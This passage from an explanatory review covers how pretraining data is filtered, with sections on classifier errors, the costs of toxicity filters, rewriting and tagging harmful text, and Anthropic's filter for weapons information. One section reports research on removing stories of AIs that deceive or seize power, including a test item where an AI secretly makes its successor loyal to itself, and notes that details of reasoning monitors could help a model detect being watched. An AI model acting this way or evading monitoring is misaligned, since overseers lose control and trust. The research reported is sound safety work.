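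Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply opposing it. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the statement averaged between three and four words. The researchers asked language models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, misclassified mention as use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It misclassified use as mention less than 5% of the time.

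They then asked whether the text itself was hateful or misinformation, which is the judgment a moderator or data filter needs. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech. A classifier trained to detect fake news flagged 95% of the false statements and 98% of the replies correcting them, so its output apparently depended on the subject rather than on what the writer said about it.

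GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies more often when it had taken a mention for a use (15.8%) than when it had recognized the mention (4.5%). That doesn't prove that one mistake caused the other, since some replies may simply be harder to read. But the errors suggest that particular words had too much influence. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies to hatred of Jews and 1.2% of replies to hatred of women. Replies about COVID-19 vaccines that contained words such as "mRNA" led to more errors than replies that openly called something a lie. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks, the standard sign of a mention, and about 10% of those without, perhaps because people quote the most offensive language word for word.

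GPT-4 wrongly flagged far fewer replies when Gligorić and colleagues gave it a definition of the distinction between use and mention, some examples, and an instruction to decide which applied before judging the text. The share of replies to hate speech that it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. For misinformation, wrongly flagged replies fell from 10.2% to 4.2%, and the share of false statements caught fell from 92% to 90%.

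GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a filter for pretraining data usually has to run on a much smaller model. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested simple classifiers, which mostly count words and short phrases, on misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 144 of the test sentences, the writer either used a slur or condemned it. The researchers hid the slur, so the classifiers had to rely on cues such as "mat bolo" ("don't say"). The best classifier spared all 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 sentences in which the writer used the slur. A small classifier can evidently learn to spare counterspeech, at least when the cues are this regular, but it will also let some abuse through.

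Deleting counterspeech from training data also removes examples of answers that most developers would want their model to give, such as a reply explaining why a claim about vaccines is false.

### How content analysts test a search

Researchers who study the news also use word lists, but they keep the matching documents instead of deleting them. Searching a newspaper archive for "cancer" will return horoscopes as well as medical reports. *Validation of database search terms for content analysis* (Stryker, Wray and colleagues, 2006) introduced a way to measure a search phrase's recall and precision, which are also used to judge data filters, with cancer news as its example. *Cancer Risk Communication in Mainstream and Ethnic Newspapers*, a study of articles from 2003, used a carefully developed phrase that required at least two mentions of cancer, a tumor or a specific type of cancer, and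 excluded astrology. Four coders then checked the results by hand.

Measuring a filter's recall and precision takes little more than counting. In *Local TV News Coverage of Racial Disparities in COVID-19*, Xu, Farkouh and colleagues (2022) had people read 100 news clips, 11 of which were relevant. Their search phrase retrieved 26 clips, including 10 of the relevant ones, so recall was 91% (10 of 11) and precision was 38% (10 of 26). Some false hits were about black objects or animals, such as a black bear. The researchers accepted the low precision because people would watch every retrieved clip and discard the irrelevant ones, whereas nobody would see the clips the search missed.

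The usual remedy for false hits is to add excluding terms, which reject a document even if it matches the rest of the phrase. Völker, Hirschauer and colleagues (2025), in *Search term validation in agricultural economics*, recorded what this does. They wanted German newspaper articles about animal welfare on farms. A broad search produced 2,699 articles, and three coders labeled a random 100 of them, finding 61 relevant and 39 irrelevant. The researchers then tried successive versions of a search phrase on those 100 articles:

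| Search phrase | Relevant articles found | Irrelevant articles found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 55 | 32 | 63% | 90% |
| With excluding terms added | 41 | 12 | 77% | 67% |
| With one exclusion dropped and more farming terms | 53 | 15 | 78% | 87% |
| Final version | 52 | 11 | 83% | 85% |

The exclusion terms, which covered subjects such as zoos and pets, removed 20 irrelevant articles and 14 relevant ones. One of the terms was for insects, which many articles about farm animals mention as an alternative source of food. People found this problem only by reading the rejected articles. Dropping the insect term and adding terms for breeding and other animals recovered most of the lost recall and slightly raised precision.

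An excluding term in a data filter spares pages that the word list would otherwise delete. If C4's filter had spared every page containing the word "patients", it would have kept many medical pages, but also erotic stories set in hospitals. Its precision would probably have risen, and its recall would have fallen.

Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because the missed documents could be anywhere. Völker and colleagues tested their final phrase on 200 new articles and got a precision of 81% and a recall of 91%, but these articles came from the same broad search as before, so any relevant articles that search had missed could not count against recall. The final phrase retrieved 4,399 articles from the full archives, so at least 1,700 of them were outside the collection that the researchers had sampled. The precision and recall figures don't cover those articles.

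A document can also contain the right word in the right sense and still be about something else. *Noise Pollution*, a study of search terms in journalism research, examined 500 articles containing "climate change", "global warming" or close variants, and found that 43% mentioned climate change only in passing or as a comparison. C4's rule was especially prone to this error because one listed word was enough to remove a page of any length.

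Few researchers check for these problems. *Noise Pollution* reviewed 105 studies that had collected texts with search terms and analyzed them automatically, and only 12% reported any measure of how well the terms worked. C4's builders could have estimated their word list's precision to within about seven percentage points by reading just 200 randomly chosen pages that it had removed. To estimate recall, they would also have had to read a larger sample of the surviving pages, since offensive pages are rarer there.

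### What developers use instead

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build web datasets. Many developers have since turned to toxicity classifiers. Others block whole websites or keep the pages that most resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Stranisci and Hardmeier, who surveyed 55 technical reports, found that this last method leaves most toxic sentences in place.

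Classifiers remove much less text than the C4 list, but they don't necessarily remove it more evenly. In the test on sentences about named people, the classifier used for Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men, a threefold difference compared with less than twofold for the word list. Perspective, at a threshold that flagged very little, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions of every group.

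Word lists remain useful as a first stage, as in the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues, where a match sends a document to a classifier instead of removing it. Xu and colleagues divided the work the same way with their news clips. The list can have poor precision because the classifier will return most of the harmless documents to the dataset. In C4, the list would have sent 7.6% of the pages to a classifier, which takes far less compute than running the classifier on every page.

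A first-stage list needs very high recall, however, because the second-stage classifier only processes the documents the list catches. If the list catches 98% of the target documents and the classifier flags 90% of those, the filter's overall recall is 0.98 × 0.90, or 88%. If the list catches only 60%, overall recall can't exceed 60%, however good the classifier is. This arrangement works well for technical subjects, since it is hard to explain how to grow a virus without some of the specialist terms, but poorly for insults and innuendo, which people can express in ordinary words.

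## Filtering toxic text and stories of misbehaving AI

Dodge and colleagues didn't train models to test the effect of the C4 word list, but other researchers have run similar experiments, mostly with toxicity classifiers instead of word lists. They filtered the training data to reduce models' tendency to write insults, threats and obscenities. Models trained on the filtered text wrote less of this, but they were also worse at recognizing toxic text, and in some experiments they were harder to make safe afterward.

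### What toxicity filters cost

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one model on C4 and three more on filtered versions of it. They scored each document for toxicity with Perspective and, for each filtered version, removed documents above a different threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. They gave each model the openings of sentences from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each. The unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the harmless openings, and the most strictly filtered model did so for 17%. For toxic openings, the figures were 87% and 41%.

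Filtering the output instead of the training data worked better. When a second classifier chose among up to four drafts of each continuation, the figures fell to 5% and 31%.

Perspective both filtered the data and scored most of the results, so part of the improvement could have come from the classifier's blind spots. Human raters also found the detoxified models less toxic overall, but they often disagreed when Perspective gave these models' text a high toxicity score. The raters didn't agree especially well with each other either, with an alpha of 0.49 on the unfiltered model's text.

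The detoxified models were also worse at predicting text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar damage from methods that act after pretraining, such as fine-tuning a model on nontoxic text. Models became worse at continuing text in African American English, and stronger detoxification widened the gap with other English. The paper traces this to bias in the labeled data that toxicity classifiers learn from. A classifier can therefore make the same mistakes about dialect as the C4 word list.

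Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured whether filtered models could still recognize toxic text. They started from a version of C4 without the word list, removed documents above various Perspective scores, and fine-tuned each resulting model on labeled examples of toxic and harmless text. Stricter filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. Most of the filters also lowered scores on question-answering tests that had nothing to do with toxicity:

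| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The researchers didn't replace the documents they removed, so having less text may explain some of the decline. It can't explain all of it, because the model in the last row also had less text and identified toxicity better than every other model, including the unfiltered one, on every test. Its filter removed the least toxic documents instead of the most toxic.

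One reason may be that toxic text is not necessarily low in quality. Documents with high toxicity scores were much longer than average and also scored higher for quality. In the Pile, another dataset that Longpre and colleagues studied, books had more profane and sexual content than other sources but were also among the best-written text. A toxicity filter can therefore remove a good novel because it contains profanity.

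### Adding toxic text on purpose

If removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognizing toxicity, adding some might make the model easier to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, starting from a theory about how language models store concepts. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. A model stores more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Pushing the model away from one concept then disturbs others with similar directions.

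They called this overlap *entanglement* and defined it for a concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*

where *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the concepts' directions, as vectors of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were the most entangled. As the researchers added examples of the rare patterns, their entanglement fell sharply toward the average for the rest.

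The researchers then trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. They measured how well the models separated toxic from harmless text by using probes, simple classifiers that each read the activations in one small part of a model. On average, probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none. But the model with 4chan data had more parts where the probes were especially accurate, and those parts matter most for the next step.

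That step was *steering*, in which a program shifts the activations away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The researchers steered the 30 parts with the most accurate probes. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of later training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better:

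| Training data | Correction | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

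The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model before correction and less toxic after either correction. The steering results are less impressive on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering brought the C4 model to about the same toxicity as the 4chan model at a slightly higher loss. The DPO results are stronger evidence, because the two models had nearly the same loss and the 4chan model was much less toxic on both sets. With supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan data lowered toxicity by only about two points.

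Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimized to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model. They used only 200 prompts, so this difference could be due to chance.

Steered models were least toxic when 4chan data made up 10% of their training data, and became more toxic again at higher shares. That figure probably won't apply to other models, because these were trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens. C4 also contains some toxic text, so the comparison is between a little toxic text and a lot of it.

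### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared deleting harmful material with several ways of keeping it in a different form. They had a GPT-4 model score 10,000 web texts from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and used these scores to train a small classifier. For each document in their dataset, they took the higher of two scores, one from this classifier and one from a larger prompted model. This raised recall but lowered precision.

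A language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. For example, it turned a web page with a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why the lynching happened. Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a reasoned refusal. The researchers then turned these dialogues into articles, which they called moral education.

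They also tagged harmful text by inserting a special marker at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length. The model learned to predict the marker near harmful material. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure considers several continuations, estimates how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely.

All of the models, each with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then went through ordinary safety training, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them on school math problems. This harmless training weakened the refusals, by an amount that depended on the pretraining data:

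| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added, with the search procedure | about 8% |

Deletion alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. However, the filter in this test was extremely strict and removed everything that scored 1 or higher out of 5. The improvements lower in the table may also have more than one cause, because refusal dialogues both show a model what harmful requests look like and give it direct practice at refusing, which the test measures.

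In a follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of the data matters. They started with safe text only and added the rewritten and refusal data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. Before any later training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. Adding the new data after 20% or 60% gave the safest results, although adding it at 0% worked best with tags and the search procedure. Models that got the new data earlier were also trained on more of it, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. But quantity can't explain everything, because the models trained on the most new data weren't always the safest.

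### Whether a model must know bad behavior to avoid it

These experiments support an argument against deleting the unwanted text. A model has to recognize a harmful request or an insult to refuse or avoid it. It learns this from examples, so a filter that removes them also removes what later safety training builds on. Users can still introduce the behavior through their prompts, and the filtered model is less prepared for it.

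O'Brien and colleagues noticed that this argument doesn't fit their own experiment, in which filtering out dangerous biology gave lasting protection, so they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests worked only slightly less well on the filtered model. The filtered model was much more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which show a model several examples of compliance before making the real request. A defense applied after pretraining, which disrupts how a model internally processes harmful requests, protected both models.

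Their explanation is that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. A laboratory protocol is precise, and few documents contain what a model would need to learn it. Complying with a request or being rude doesn't require any particular fact, and a model can learn either behavior from almost any text. If that is right, the argument that models need bad examples holds for toxicity but not for virology.

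The hypothesis is plausible, but this evidence is indirect. The biology models were four times as large as those of Maini and colleagues, and the filters and tests also differed. The few-shot result is especially hard to interpret, because the biology model could also use dangerous facts supplied in its prompt. A direct test would filter a body of knowledge and a propensity out of the same dataset, train models of the same size, and measure how much of each returns with further training.

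In the experiments of Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues, filtering reduced how often models wrote toxic text, but it is unclear whether such reductions last. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that they often don't. Models trained without any unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones, and fine-tuning on safe images alone made every model less safe. For language models, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing harmful actions from fine-tuning data did not remove the tendency toward them.

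### Removing stories about misbehaving AI

The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them may learn that AIs behave this way, and then do so itself when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of developers or users. Rathi and Radford treat filtering out such stories as a separate problem from filtering out dangerous capabilities.

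In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with models of 6.9 billion parameters, the same size as the biology models. They removed any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. They replaced it by repeating some of the remaining documents, so that all models trained on about the same amount of text.

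The researchers designed the rules to catch all 230 of their labeled examples of hostile AI and similar characters while removing less than a tenth of the data. Because they used those same examples to build the rules, recall on new documents is probably below 100%. They deliberately accepted low precision. Many of the terms that triggered the rules most often were ordinary machine-learning vocabulary, and one deleted document, from a podcast transcript, was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The researchers say the rules are probably unsuitable for a commercial model.

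Other models were trained on the unfiltered data plus generated documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI acts well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals.

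The table gives the share of bad choices. "Covered" questions concern scenarios that also appear in the generated documents. "New" questions come from a textbook for which the researchers generated no documents. The last column gives results on the covered questions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless:

| Pretraining data | Covered questions | New questions | After later training |
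|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering lowered the share of bad choices by 14 percentage points on the covered questions, and adding good examples lowered it by 36 points. The good examples worked about as well on new questions, so the model hadn't just memorized the right answers. Once the good examples were in the data, filtering lowered the share by only another five points. After later training, that advantage shrank to two points. It reversed slightly when the prompt contained only the question and instructions for answering, but not when the prompt also told the model it was an AI assistant.

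The good examples also described bad behavior, since the AI in them often considers a harmful action and explains why it rejects it. This fits the view that models benefit from seeing bad behavior in the right context. In a separate comparison, fiction featuring kind AI characters worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions, so the content of the examples mattered too.

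In the third row, bad examples spread throughout pretraining made the model worse at first, but surprisingly, after later training it made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes a behavior easier to correct, as Li and colleagues did for toxicity. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the model stayed worse than the unfiltered one, at 42% to 43%. It's unclear from this experiment when or why early exposure might help.

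In this case deletion did change a propensity, and part of the change survived later training, which counts against a general rule that filters don't work on propensities. The results better support a narrower version of the hypothesis, that filtering can make a behavior less common but a little training brings it back. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all of them began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Neither filtering nor good examples prevented this. Harmless fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions left the scores about the same.

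The filtered model seemed to lose little capability. It averaged 48% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model and 45% to 47% for models trained on unfiltered data with good examples added. But none of the seven tests focuses on knowledge of AI, where this filter probably did the most damage. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, because each cost about $35,000, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, which models of this size can't do.

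### Deletion, tagging and rewriting

Deletion requires the fewest resources of the three methods, and developers still use it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual material and personal data before pretraining, then training a separate model on safety and transferring its behavior to the final model.

Rewriting takes more computation than deletion because a language model has to generate the replacement text, which came to about 100 billion tokens for Maini and colleagues, but it can keep useful information that deletion would lose. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators considered both the harm of keeping a sentence and the harm of removing it. They marked some sentences as invitations to use drugs, but one annotator wanted to keep an explanation of how warts are examined because people with warts could use it. If a document contained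 both a drug invitation and the explanation about warts, a filter that works on whole documents would have to keep or delete both, while a rewrite could remove only the invitation.

Tagging leaves the original text in place, so a false positive does less damage than it would with deletion. Tagging works better when the model learns the tags early. When Maini and colleagues introduced them only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the math training, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data. In tests by Li and colleagues, an older method that labels each text with its toxicity roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen but barely changed it on RealToxicityPrompts.

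The search procedure that uses the tags has two drawbacks. Sam and colleagues found that with the search switched on, models that had learned the tags earlier refused harmless requests somewhat more often. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can switch the search off.

Neither tagging nor rewriting suits dangerous knowledge. Tagging a recipe for a weapon leaves it in the training data, and so does a rewrite that preserves the facts. The same problem can arise in text about AI. Tice and colleagues favor adding good examples over deleting bad ones, but they make an exception for detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

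## Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Deletion is the remaining option for dangerous knowledge, and Chen and colleagues tried it at Anthropic in August 2025. They filtered training data for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several classifiers before choosing one, and the classifier with the best test score did not make the best filter.

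### Five kinds of classifier

Some of the classifiers relied on a *constitution*, which is a written list of permitted and restricted content. The five kinds differed greatly in how much computation they needed:

| Classifier | How it scores a document | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the document with the constitution | Very high |
| Loss comparison | Two versions of a large model try to predict the document | Very high |
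| Fine-tuned | A small model applies what it learned from labeled examples | Much lower |
| Bag of words | A simple program weighs the words and pairs of adjacent words | Orders of magnitude lower again |
| Name matching | A program counts how densely listed names occur | Lowest |

The loss comparison uses *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A model that gives every correct token a 10% probability has a perplexity of 10, and at 20% the perplexity is 5. Chen and colleagues made a "canary" model that specialized in weapons information, either by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents or by putting such documents in its prompt. They flagged a document if the canary's perplexity was much lower than the ordinary model's. They compared two models because some texts are easy or hard to predict whatever their subject. A badly spelled soup recipe has a high perplexity for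 both models, so the comparison doesn't flag it.

The researchers had no labeled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had language models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of that model trained not to refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

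The prompted classifier had the highest F1 on these documents, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Chen and colleagues did not calculate an F1 for name matching, which they designed to catch only some of the harmful documents.

### A better test score and a worse filter

The small fine-tuned classifier did the main scan. Chen and colleagues tried it alone, with name matching flagging text in parallel, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. They trained models on data filtered each way, at several thresholds, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data.

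The fine-tuned classifier reduced weapons knowledge when used alone. Adding name matching didn't consistently help, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing the listed names. With the prompted classifier as a second step, the reduction disappeared and WMDP scores rose slightly. The small rise may be noise, but the loss of the whole reduction is less likely to be.

Chen and colleagues suggest that, besides the mismatch between real and synthetic documents, harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Real conversations were often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data hardly captures, and some flagged exchanges were harmless discussions of current events.

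The difference between synthetic and real text probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Anthropic's method uses the constitution to generate synthetic training examples (Willison, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The fine-tuned classifier probably learned from such examples too, yet it worked on real documents.

The way the two classifiers were combined may also matter. A second classifier usually reviews only the documents that the first has flagged. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so here, it could return documents to the dataset but couldn't remove any that the small classifier had missed. Returning documents is useful if they are harmless, but since the reduction disappeared, they probably included many of those from which the model learned most about weapons. F1 doesn't measure this because it counts every missed document equally.

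Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch in research on image models. In *Data Filtering Networks*, they used models that match pictures with captions to select training data from the web. A model's accuracy at recognizing images did not predict how good a training set it would select. One model was about as good a filter as OpenAI's, though its accuracy was 30% lower. When the researchers mixed a little unfiltered web data into the filter model's own training set, its accuracy fell only slightly, but the data it selected became much worse.

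The parallel is loose, because Fang and colleagues were selecting good examples and tested their filter models on a different task. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on the actual task of telling harmful documents from harmless ones, and the score was still misleading. Both groups discovered the problem only by training models on the filtered data.

It remains unclear how much a given classifier error changes the finished model. Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) did not systematically vary their classifier's quality, and they list the effect of false positives and missed subjects among their open questions.

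### Test documents written from the benchmark

Chen and colleagues used WMDP first to generate the harmful test documents and then to measure what the trained models knew about weapons. They also used MMLU's chemistry and biology questions to generate the harmless test documents and to measure any loss of legitimate knowledge.

The F1 scores are weaker evidence about web pages because the test documents were all answers to exam questions, with no news reports, novels or policy papers. A classifier could score well by learning to distinguish WMDP's subjects from school and college science. The two sets of documents also came from different versions of Claude, which may have differed in style.

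The overlap doesn't explain the fall in WMDP scores. Both twins answered the same questions, and the synthetic documents served to test the classifiers, so they gave neither twin an advantage. If anything, the overlap should have favored classifiers that were good at removing what WMDP tests. This makes it more surprising that filtering with the prompted classifier didn't lower WMDP scores, even though that classifier was best at recognizing answers to WMDP questions.

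It is less certain that the fall extends to weapons knowledge outside WMDP, because the benchmark's questions are deliberately a step removed from the most dangerous facts. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and found that two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. WMDP is therefore a reasonable proxy for dangerous biology, although a filter might not generalize in the same way as unlearning.

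WMDP has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons, so the measured reduction gives little information about that half of the filter's stated target. Its first version had 1,520 questions on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cybersecurity, and the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 in total.

Chen and colleagues also chose their filter by comparing results on WMDP and on MMLU's science questions, then reported results on the same tests at one selected threshold. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the benefit. Testing the chosen filter on new questions would have avoided this.

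### What "33% relative" means

At the selected threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or 2.9 percentage points. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25% right. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

= (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

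The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing, a loss reported as 33%. The fraction kept would be 1 if the filter made no difference and 0 if it reduced the model to guessing. If we assume that each model picks at random among all four options whenever it can't produce the answer, the unfiltered model could produce about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%.

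Subtracting the 25% expected from chance is sensible, because no filter can take away correct guesses. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so each point of accuracy lost counts as a reduction of more than 11%. If the unfiltered model had scored 80%, the same 2.9-point drop would have been a reduction of about 5%.

A model can also beat 25% without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Both of Anthropic's models scored well below that, but clues like answer length may still have helped them beat 25%. If such clues accounted for 3 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above 25%, and filtering didn't affect those 3 points, the rest would have fallen from 5.7 points to 2.8, or by about half.

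Chen and colleagues give both accuracies as ±0.4 points without defining the range. If it is one standard error, and the two errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 22% to 44%. However, the range seems too narrow to include the luck of which questions are on the test. For a single model, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

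SE = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. With *p* at 33.7%, this is 0.7 points for all 4,157 questions in the first version of WMDP, and 1.1 points for the 1,932 on biology and chemistry. The ±0.4 may instead describe variation between repeated measurements.

The unfiltered model also knew little about weapons. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported that GPT-4 answered 82% of the biology questions and 60% of the chemistry questions correctly, while Zephyr-7B, a small open model, got 66% and 44%. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized and don't report what share of the data they removed, so it is hard to predict how the same filter would affect a stronger model. Anthropic's recent models are far more capable. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported in September 2026 that the company now restricts many of their answers to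 questions about biological research that could be used for good or harm.

### The cost to harmless subjects

Chen and colleagues measured collateral loss on five tests. For mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, they used accuracy. For prose and computer code they used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better, and reversed its direction:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

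If filtering raised perplexity from 10 to 10.5, for example, the score would be 0.95. A score of 0.95 on a multiple-choice test would mean that the model had lost 5% of its advantage over guessing, so the two scores aren't equivalent.

Across thresholds, the selected filter did not seem to harm performance on prose, code, overall MMLU, or chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores fell at some thresholds and rose at others, which looks more like noise than damage. At the selected threshold of 0.939, no test showed a significant drop. When the researchers compared different filters, however, they found that filtering too aggressively mainly harmed chemistry and biology.

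Filtering is most likely to harm these subjects because they overlap so much with the target. A paper on modifying viruses uses much the same vocabulary as one on gene therapy, so a classifier is more likely to confuse the two. Even a perfect classifier would do some damage, because removing a document that belongs to the target also removes any ordinary cell biology it explains.

Unlearning shows how concentrated such damage can be. When Li and colleagues used it to remove dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model's MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and its college biology score hardly changed. But its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. Filtering works differently and may be gentler, but a test of general biology could miss any similar damage it caused. Physics is the subject closest to nuclear weapons, and Chen and colleagues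 report it only as part of the overall MMLU score.

### The smallest loss the tests could detect

A finding of no significant drop is reassuring only if the test could have detected a drop large enough to matter. The test's high school and college sections in biology and chemistry have 757 questions in total, according to the counts in *MMLU*, EvalScope's guide to running it.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, because both will tend to find the same ones hard. The standard error of the difference is then

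SE of difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂ )

where *r* is the correlation between the models' scores. Chen and colleagues report only relative scores for MMLU, so the calculation needs some assumptions. Suppose that both models got about 40% right and that *r* was 0.5. The standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant drop, the real drop must be about 2.8 times as large as the standard error:

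| Test | Questions | Smallest drop detected 80% of the time | Share of the advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 757 | 5.0 points | 33% |
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 1.2 points | 8% |

Under these assumptions, if the model had lost a third of its advantage in biology and chemistry, the same proportion as it lost in weapons knowledge, the test would have missed the loss one time in five. It would have missed a loss of a sixth about 70% of the time. The full MMLU can detect smaller drops, but biology and chemistry make up only 5% of it, so a 5-point drop confined to those subjects would lower the overall score by less than 0.3 points.

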